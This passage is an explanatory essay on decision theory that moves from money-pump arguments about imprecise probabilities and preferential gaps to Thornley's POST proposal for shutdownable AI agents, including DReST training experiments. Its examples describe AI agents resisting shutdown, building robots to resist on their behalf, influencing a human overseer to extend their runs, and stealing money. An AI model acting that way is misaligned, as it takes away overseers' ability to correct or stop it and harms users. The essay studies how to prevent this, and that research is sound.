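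Elga then presents defenders of imprecise probabilities with a dilemma. Permissive rules let the agent refuse both bets. Strict rules don't, but they defeat the purpose of having a range. For example, if the agent must bet as though the probability were at the midpoint of its range, it must put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, even though its evidence is too vague to fix a probability.

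One possible reply is that refusing both bets is irrational even though neither refusal is irrational by itself. This reply denies rational decomposition, and Gustafsson cites Elga as defending a similar principle.

### Which of Elga's premises to reject

Levi rejected the main premise. He thought that an agent was free to evaluate one decision by one probability in its range and the next by another. This is the pattern in Rabinowicz's counter-example, except that Levi didn't consider the result irrational. Elga finds this implausible but says that he has no further argument against it.

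Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich instead rejected Elga's claim that a particular cautious rule permits both refusals. Under this rule, the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected gain is highest. Taken separately, both bets look bad, with lowest expected gains of −$5 and −$7.50. But suppose the agent looks ahead:

1. If it has accepted the first bet, adding the second guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a lowest expected gain of −$5. So it would accept.
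2. If it has refused the first bet, the second has a lowest expected gain of −$7.50. So it would refuse and end up with nothing.
3. Accepting the first bet therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so the agent accepts both.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes the point. He adds that the cautious rule is odd in its own way, because it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

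For example, suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $30 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The expected gain is $10, so the agent would accept the bet. But first it can learn whether "heads" and H match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, heads is as likely as H, so its probability ranges from 10% to 80%. If they don't, it ranges from 20% to 90%. The lowest expected gain is then −$6 if they match and −$2 if they don't, so the agent would refuse the bet whatever it learned. It would therefore pay almost $10 not to find out. Like the holiday agent at the first of Gustafsson's four offers, it pays now because of how it expects to choose later.

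The result for the cautious agent also depends on the bets coming in sequence. Rabinowicz points out that if both bets are offered at once and the agent considers each in isolation, it refuses both. Sahlin and Weirich assume that an agent deciding about both at once would also consider accepting them together.

Sarah Moss lets the agent adopt one probability from its range and act on it. As long as the agent keeps to that probability, it accepts at least one bet. Moss thus rejects the assumption that the whole range governs every choice. She also corrected Elga's account of the midpoint rule by showing that an agent who follows it may bet in ways that no exact probability would justify. Elga thinks this makes the rule even worse than he had claimed.

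Two other replies concern Elga's requirement on sequences, which he claims is satisfied by exact probabilities but by no promising theory of imprecise ones. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga hasn't established all of this. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about sequences of decisions are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can choose rationally without them.

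Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction also keeps the bettor from refusing both bets, and it doesn't conflict with separability. If the bettor refuses the first bet, it might end up with nothing, which is worse than the $5 it might get by accepting. But no outcome it might get by accepting is worse than any outcome it might get by refusing. The rule therefore requires it to accept the first bet, although the same rule costs the holiday agent $50.

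### An agent that knows what it will pick

The natural objection to the precaution principle is that the agent controls its later choice. If it swaps the scuba trip for the safari today, it can still avoid a loss by keeping the safari tomorrow. Avoiding the first swap would make sense if someone else were going to make the later choice.

Gustafsson answers with future-choice independence, which implies that keeping the safari later can't make today's swap rational. This seems right. If two agents have the same evidence, beliefs and preferences and make the same swap, it would be strange to call one irrational today because of what it does tomorrow.

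But since the agent's *beliefs* about tomorrow can still matter, one could hold that the first swap is fine if the agent has good reason to expect that it will keep the safari. Perhaps it has always settled such ties in favour of safaris, or its designer built it to do so. This view is consistent with future-choice independence, because it treats agents with the same evidence alike, and with separability, because it doesn't imply that taking A− tomorrow would be irrational.

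It can't accept the irrationality of single sourings, the principle that condemns the sequence A, B, A− whenever the agent knew which offers were coming, even if the agent had excellent reason to expect to stop at B. Gustafsson can reply that an agent in control at both steps can't excuse itself by saying that it surprised itself. But he also holds that the agent did nothing irrational when it surprised itself. It is hard to see why a well-founded prediction should make no difference, so the irrationality of single sourings is probably the premise to reject.

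An agent that isn't sure what it will pick has more reason for caution, but less than the precaution principle implies. Let q be the probability that it will take A− after the first swap. Swapping then has an expected sea score of 6 + 3q and an expected wildlife score of 10 − 5q, while keeping A scores 10 for sea and 6 for wildlife. The agent prefers to keep A only if q is at least 80%. Below that, it has a gap between keeping A and swapping.

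The threshold is the same at the third of the four offers, where taking the free safari beats going on only if the agent is at least 80% likely to pay for it at the last offer. Gustafsson's principle requires the agent to take this precaution at any probability, including zero.

(This calculation judges gambles by their expected scores, which not everyone accepts for agents with gaps.)

If the agent were indifferent between the two trips, even a small chance of paying $50 would be a good reason to avoid the swap. This case may explain some of the precaution principle's appeal. But if the agent has a gap between the trips, a small risk of a worse scuba trip doesn't settle the comparison, just as a small bonus doesn't.

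Precautionary backward induction has a further problem. By this more general rule, the agent must take:

- B rather than a later choice between B− and A+;
- that later choice rather than A;
- A rather than a later choice between A− and B+;
- that later choice rather than B.

If all four are available at once, the rule makes each of them irrational to choose over another of the four. Thornley's cycle of lotteries has the same structure. Gustafsson might take this as more evidence against preferential gaps. But the agent can obviously do well by going on to either later choice and taking the trip with the bonus, since nothing available is better than A+ or B+. The narrower precaution principle avoids this problem because it never requires the agent to go on.

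### The four offers without the precaution principle

If the precaution principle fails, the agent no longer has to take the free safari at the third offer or pay $50 at the first. What its preferences require at the first offer depends on what it expects to do if it refuses:

| What the agent expects to do later | What it must do at the first offer |
|---|---|
| Refuse everything and keep A | Refuse |
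| Refuse the second offer, then take the safari | Nothing; it may pay $50 or refuse |
| Pay $100 at the second offer | Pay $50 |

An agent has to pay $50 only if it expects to pay $100, and its preferences don't require it to pay the $100. So they still allow it to lose money in the pump, but no longer force it to.

The permitted loss can be very likely. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has a gap, knows it does this, and judges its prospects by their expected scores. It then has a gap at all four offers. It pays $50 for the scuba trip half the time, $100 for the scuba trip a quarter of the time, and $50 for the safari one time in sixteen. So 13 times out of 16, it pays for a trip it could have had for free, though its preferences neither required nor ruled out any of its choices.

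## What the dispute means for AI agents designed to accept shutdown

Money pumps became a topic in AI safety because of an argument about machines that nobody had built yet:

1. Highly capable AI agents will avoid dominated plans.
2. An agent that avoids dominated plans acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.
3. An agent that maximizes expected utility will usually care whether people shut it down, and may try to stop them.

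If all three steps hold, we can expect capable agents to resist shutdown even if we know little about their goals or training. An agent with preferential gaps doesn't maximize expected utility, so if it can still avoid dominated plans, step 2 is false. A designer might then use gaps to build an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down.

### The theorems behind the second step

Writers on AI safety often supported step 2 by referring to "coherence theorems". In 2023, Thornley went through the theorems they cited and argued that none of them supports it:

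- Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent fits expected utility theory exactly when its preferences satisfy certain axioms, one of which is Completeness. Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey, proved results of the same kind. None of these results mentions dominated plans.
- Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief and not its preferences.
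- The Complete Class Theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

That leaves money-pump arguments such as Gustafsson's, which aren't theorems. They are also about what is rational, while step 2 is a prediction about what capable agents will be like. An agent that reliably refuses to choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier is a counterexample to that prediction.

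In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Adam Bales examines the same inference, which he calls "the EU argument". He recommends using several kinds of model for artificial general intelligence (AI at least as cognitively capable as humans). He adds that a formal model of how such a system makes decisions sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, the system is likely to develop.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a forum post from May 2026, also discusses goals and is mainly an argument against step 3. A utility function can depend on an agent's own actions and its whole history, not just the state of the world. Suppose a trading agent cares only about profit. We can define a second agent that gets utility from copying the first when the first would act legally, and from making no trade otherwise. The second agent maximizes a utility function and never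 makes an illegal trade.

The post acknowledges that people who fear utility maximizers mostly mean a narrower kind that cares only about the state of the whole world. Such agents may be easier to train. The developer of a trading agent, for example, learns the day's profit much sooner than whether a trade was legal. The post's "very naive" estimate is that training a profit-seeker first and then a law-abiding imitator might double the cost. On this view, decision theory doesn't rule out safe agents, but it is still unclear what they would cost.

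It seems logically possible for an agent to have a complete ranking that places every act of resisting shutdown at the bottom. But Thornley doubts that developers can train an aversion to resisting shutdown that is strong and general enough to hold in all circumstances, so he looks for a solution in the structure of the agent's preferences.

### A button and a complete ranking

Thornley supports step 3 with a theorem from 2024, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates. The agent can try to prevent the pressing of its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes that:

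- the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer;
- it prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better;
- moving probability between lotteries it regards as equally good makes no difference to it;
- it chooses by backward induction;
- it doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows.

If the agent prefers the outcome it expects if the shutdown button is not pressed to the outcome it expects if the button is pressed, it will reliably choose to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to get the button pressed. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. Three options that make the chance of a press 10%, 50% and 90% are then worth 9.4, 7 and 4.6, so the agent chooses the first.

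This applies only if the agent has a preference, but Completeness makes such a preference hard to avoid. Suppose an agent with complete and transitive preferences is indifferent between a short run and a long one. If the long run then gets slightly better, the agent will prefer to stay on. It could avoid this only by being indifferent between every short run and every long run. Such an agent would let people shut it down, but any two short runs would each be exactly as good as the same long run, so it would be indifferent between them too and wouldn't care how well it did its job.

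In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) cite theorems on agents' incentives to prevent or cause shutdown and note that each theorem assumes Completeness.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down once asked, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that respects human wishes would also mind tampering with the button after a request, so Thornley's last assumption would fail.

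The objection works for agents with roughly decent values, but Thornley's proposal is meant as a failsafe for agents whose values have gone wrong. Thorstad answers that "would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe" is a much stronger claim than "won't always do what we want", and that anyone who relies on the stronger claim has to defend it. A failsafe can be worth having even if the failure is unlikely, though, so a lot depends on how serious its drawbacks are.

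### No preference between short runs and long ones

In an earlier post, *The shutdown problem*, Thornley argues that denying agents the means to resist shutdown would also deny them tools that make them useful, such as web browsing and robot limbs. He therefore asks which preferences would keep an agent both useful and willing to shut down.

His answer concerns trajectories, meaning everything that happens to the agent up to shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

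- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories that end in shutdown at different times.

For example, an agent might prefer making five paperclips to making four if it shuts down on Tuesday either way, and likewise for Friday, but have no preference between any Tuesday outcome and any Friday outcome. An extra $200 was enough to create a preference between the two holidays, but no number of extra paperclips would make this agent prefer a Friday outcome to a Tuesday one, or the reverse.

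Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X when offered the two, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses stochastically.

The gap in the agent's preferences doesn't by itself stop it from interfering with its shutdown button. Suppose the agent could give up one paperclip to turn a guaranteed shutdown on Tuesday into a guaranteed shutdown on Friday. It has no preference between the two outcomes, so it would sometimes make the trade. Thornley agrees that this would be bad, and he needs further conditions to rule it out.

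First, he argues that competent agents won't face choices like this. If an agent were certain that it wouldn't shut down on Friday, no evidence could change its mind, and it would bet against a Friday shutdown on any terms. A competent agent therefore gives every possible shutdown time some probability, whatever it does. Its options are then "same-length lotteries", which cover the same shutdown times with different probabilities.

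The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. POST and three conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet imply that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. One of the three is Negative Dominance, the principle that ruled out preferring a coin toss between the two holidays to the city break.
2. If an agent lacks a preference between several lotteries, it prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. Thornley calls this condition ILPACS, short for "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts".
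3. Together these imply Neutrality: the agent never pays to shift probability between shutdown times.
4. Resisting shutdown almost always has a cost. For nearly every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that the agent likes at least as much at every possible shutdown time and more at some.
5. The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one. So, whenever resisting is costly in this sense, it doesn't resist.

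In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about paperclips and can either allow shutdown or give up a paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each of the two possible shutdown times. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either time.

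### Whether an agent with gaps would refuse to pay

This derivation relies mainly on ILPACS. Thornley illustrates it with a customer who has no preference between ice-cream flavours and is about to get a free ice cream, with the flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. The server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley thinks the customer would refuse, whether or not their preferences are complete.

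This isn't true of every agent with gaps. Suppose the holiday agent has a 90% chance of the scuba trip and a 10% chance of the safari, and can pay $50 to reverse the odds. If it judges lotteries by expected scores, paying lowers its sea score from 9.6 to 5.4 but raises its wildlife score from 6.4 to 8.6. The agent therefore has a gap between paying and not paying, so it may pay.

Thornley gives two further reasons for ILPACS. First, it would be strange to let the wheel decide on Monday, when you could choose a flavour yourself, and then pay to bias it on Tuesday. Second, training will discourage such payments. If an agent picks at random between two identical cups of coffee, the user presumably doesn't mind which one it brings, and would object if it spent money to influence the choice. The second reason is more useful to a designer, because it gives a way to produce the behaviour even if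 some reasonable agents would lack it.

Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) excludes plans strictly beaten by one available earlier. Petersen's guarantees for DSM in trees with chance events assume that the agent judges plans by their expected scores. A neutral agent doesn't, so those guarantees don't automatically apply to it. His results for trees without chance events do apply, as long as the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. According to Thornley, Petersen has derived Neutrality from POST in unpublished work, using a different condition in place of ILPACS.

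### Complete preferences in deployment

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose the agent can earn $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early, and the second is better if it comes late. A useful agent must be able to invest, so Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's value for each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. If a dollar counts equally at both times, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

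Such an agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down. It doesn't have to believe this, which Thornley considers an advantage over proposals to give agents false beliefs about shutdown.

Neutrality+ ranks all lotteries that cover the same finite set of shutdown times. If Thornley is right that a competent agent chooses only between such lotteries, a deployed agent's preferences over its actual options will be complete, so there will be no gap for Gustafsson's four-offer pump to exploit. Thornley calls the gaps' role "vital but indirect". In training, developers offer the agent choices between trajectories of different lengths and teach it to have preferential gaps between them. Those gaps are supposed to make the agent ignore the probabilities of different shutdown times after deployment.

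But neutral agents violate Independence, the axiom about mixing two lotteries with the same third one, and Gustafsson has money pumps for that axiom too. Thornley shows how the violation could cause trouble. Suppose that an agent is about to get good or bad news, with equal probability:

- After bad news, it will earn nothing more and shut down late.
- After good news, it has an 80% chance of shutting down early, but if it doesn't, it will earn another $3.

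Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. The robot leaves average earnings at early shutdown unchanged at $2. It raises average earnings at late shutdown from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more of the late shutdowns then follow good news. If the robot is free, a neutral agent builds it. But if the same agent waited for the news, it would pay nothing to resist shutdown, whether the news was good or bad.

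Thornley doesn't expect this to be a serious problem in practice. The agent has to be able to bind itself or another agent in advance, which will usually take resources, and if it takes enough of them the agent will prefer not to do it. He also considers whether the threat of money pumps would lead a neutral agent to change its own preferences. He replies that this would be difficult and use up resources, and that the agent would choose the method that uses the fewest, which people would probably notice. These replies are reasonable, but they are predictions about real systems and don't follow from POST.

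### A tree in which DSM requires shutdown

The gaps still matter for an agent that has learned POST and sees its options as having definite lengths. The following example is ours, not Thornley's or Petersen's.

An agent collects coins. At node 1, it can accept a long run worth 10 coins (L) or wait. If it waits, it chooses at node 2 between a long run worth 9 coins (L−) and a short run worth nothing (S). The agent prefers L to L− and has a preferential gap between S and each long run.

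At the start, DSM allows both L and S, so the agent may wait. If it waits, DSM rules out L− because L was available, and the agent has to take the short run, S. DSM would still require the short run even if it lost the user five coins, provided that no better run of the same length was available at the start.

If the agent had been offered only L− and S from the start, it could have chosen either, so this isn't a preference for shutdown. The rule also works the other way if we switch the lengths. If the agent passes up a short run worth 10 coins and then has to choose between a short run worth 9 and a long run worth nothing, DSM requires the long run.

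Both versions are bad for the user. In the first, the agent shuts down with nothing when it could have earned 9 coins. The second is more worrying for safety, because the agent reliably chooses to stay on. Someone who wanted to keep it running could do so by first offering it a slightly better early shutdown, which it would decline.

Thornley's own rule for choosing among several options gives a different result. It requires the agent to choose stochastically among all the options that maximality allows, regardless of what it turned down earlier. At node 2, the agent would therefore sometimes take L− and follow a dominated plan. An agent that sees its options this way can't follow both rules.

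Thornley's further conditions can remove the problem. Suppose that no option fixes the shutdown time, and that the short run is now a plan to wind down, which makes early shutdown very likely:

| Option | Coins if shutdown is early | Coins if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the job now | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Accept it later | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Wind down | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Neutrality alone doesn't determine a ranking between winding down and either job, since winding down is better at one shutdown time and the job is better at the other. If the agent has a gap between them, DSM still requires it to wind down after it has passed up the first job. But an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and counts coins equally at both times ranks the options by their total coins across the two times. It accepts the job now, and if it reached node 2 by mistake, it would accept the job there. It has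 no gap at either node, so its history doesn't affect its choices.

If winding down earned only 3 coins at early shutdown and 8 at late shutdown, Neutrality alone would rule it out. Thornley thinks cases like this are the norm, because causing shutdown uses resources just as resisting it does.

### Training agents to vary the length of their runs

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) reported the first experiment on the proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They trained simple agents to collect coins in a gridworld, a small grid of cells that the agent moves through one step at a time. The agent shuts down after a fixed number of steps unless it presses a button that delays shutdown.

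Their training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through a series of runs in grids that look the same. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

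If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, repeating the first length in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. If the agent chooses the same length every time, the multiplier falls to about 0.2 by the 32nd run. The agent can't tell which run it is in or remember what it chose before, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can in the time available.

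The researchers score agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths. With two lengths, it runs from 0 (the agent always chooses the same one) to 1 (it chooses each equally often). Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues found that the agents learned to be both neutral and useful, and published a journal version of the work in December 2025. Cullen and colleagues point out that this work used only one gridworld and a simple learning algorithm that stores its policy in a table.

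Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. In the new gridworlds, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. (An agent choosing between two lengths would score 0.75 if it picked one of them about 79% of the time.) They also scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The researchers hadn't expected the higher usefulness scores and suspect that random choices kept the agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds.

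They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written versions of the task, and it scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a larger experiment with two language models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered two short runs and two long runs, with one good and one bad run of each length. The researchers then used 500 prompts about new kinds of task to test whether the models had learned POST.

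Another 500 prompts tested Neutrality. In these, the model could make a longer run more likely, but only by accepting a lower score at every possible shutdown time. This trade always raised the expected score, so a model that maximized expected score would make it, while a neutral model never would. The training prompts had involved no chance, so this kind of choice was new to the model.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
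|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Mean probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts on which paying is the likeliest answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The first three rows show that the models learned POST almost perfectly on these tasks. The last two are better evidence for Thornley's theory, because the models had no training on Neutrality. Llama's figure fell from 0.418 to 0.227, whereas it would have moved towards 0.5 if training had only made the models more random.

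Still, Neutrality requires the agent never to pay, and these models paid with an average probability of 23% to 30%. The last row is close to zero because it counts only the most likely answer to each prompt. A model that samples its answers, as language models often do, would pay fairly often.

Control prompts gave mixed results. When influencing shutdown raised the score at every shutdown time, Qwen favoured it, as it should. Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even then, so it had probably learned something closer to a rule against influencing shutdown than to Neutrality. In an earlier experiment, the prompts gave a smaller Llama model the option to influence a human overseer to make longer runs more likely. Training lowered the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%.

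These experiments use single prompts and separate runs through a grid. None tests sequential trades, in which the agent turns down an option and is later offered something worse, so they don't show whether a trained agent would follow DSM, follow Thornley's rule, or pick again at random. DReST also deliberately hides the agent's choices in earlier runs from it, whereas both rules require information about earlier options within a sequence. A simple test would offer a model the coin tree above, then the node 2 choice on its own, and compare how often it takes the short run in each case.

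*ShutdownMod* (2026), which lists Thornley as a corresponding author, provides a way to test agents on more realistic tasks. It inserts a shutdown request into a recorded agent trajectory and lets the agent check that the request is valid before deciding whether to stop. The test measures compliance with shutdown requests, not how an agent handles a series of trades.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's second objection is that POST makes agents less useful. He describes a gridworld in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button, and only the longer run gives the agent time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares its run only with the best run of the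 same length.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be a measure closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent that scored well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and they think such an agent would be liable to resist shutdown. They plan to test whether neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off having kept the money. That person's mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which you can pay someone $10 to protect your car. Paying is worthwhile because you prefer an intact windscreen and $10 less to a smashed windscreen. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This answers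 the objection that the agent reasons badly, but the user may well prefer the longer run and still loses out.

Thornley gives an example in which being neutral about when it is shut down greatly lowers an agent's expected return. An agent that cares only about the user's bank balance can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It has a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100 if it works, but a 1% chance if it steals. Whether shutdown comes early or late, stealing brings in a dollar more, so a neutral agent steals, even though working has an expected return of about $100 and stealing about $3.

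He replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about the law as well as money. The agent can also protect itself from other dangers. For example, a neutral robot can wait for a gap in the traffic, because POST concerns only the timing of the shutdown signal, and a robot damaged by a car hasn't received one.

Neutral agents may still resist shutdown in some situations. An agent might treat surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve much more in that case. In Thornley's example, it expects 3 paperclips if it allows shutdown and keeps running anyway, but 10 if it resists and keeps running. Neutrality then doesn't settle the choice, and on equal scales Neutrality+ favours resisting. Thornley argues that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, and that the agent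 would therefore resist so little that its chance of a late shutdown would barely change, from 10% to 10.01% in his example.

An agent could also build other agents that resist shutdown. The later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes in its discussion that POST doesn't guarantee against this. Thornley answers that the easiest way for an agent to make new agents is to copy itself, and exact copies would be neutral too. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing if the only benefit was a later shutdown.

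All of this assumes that developers can train POST more reliably than they can train good values. Thornley expects that they can, because POST is simple and the length of a run is easy to observe, so developers can reward POST accurately. Nobody has tested this yet. The later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* leaves the test to future work, which would compare how well POST and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.
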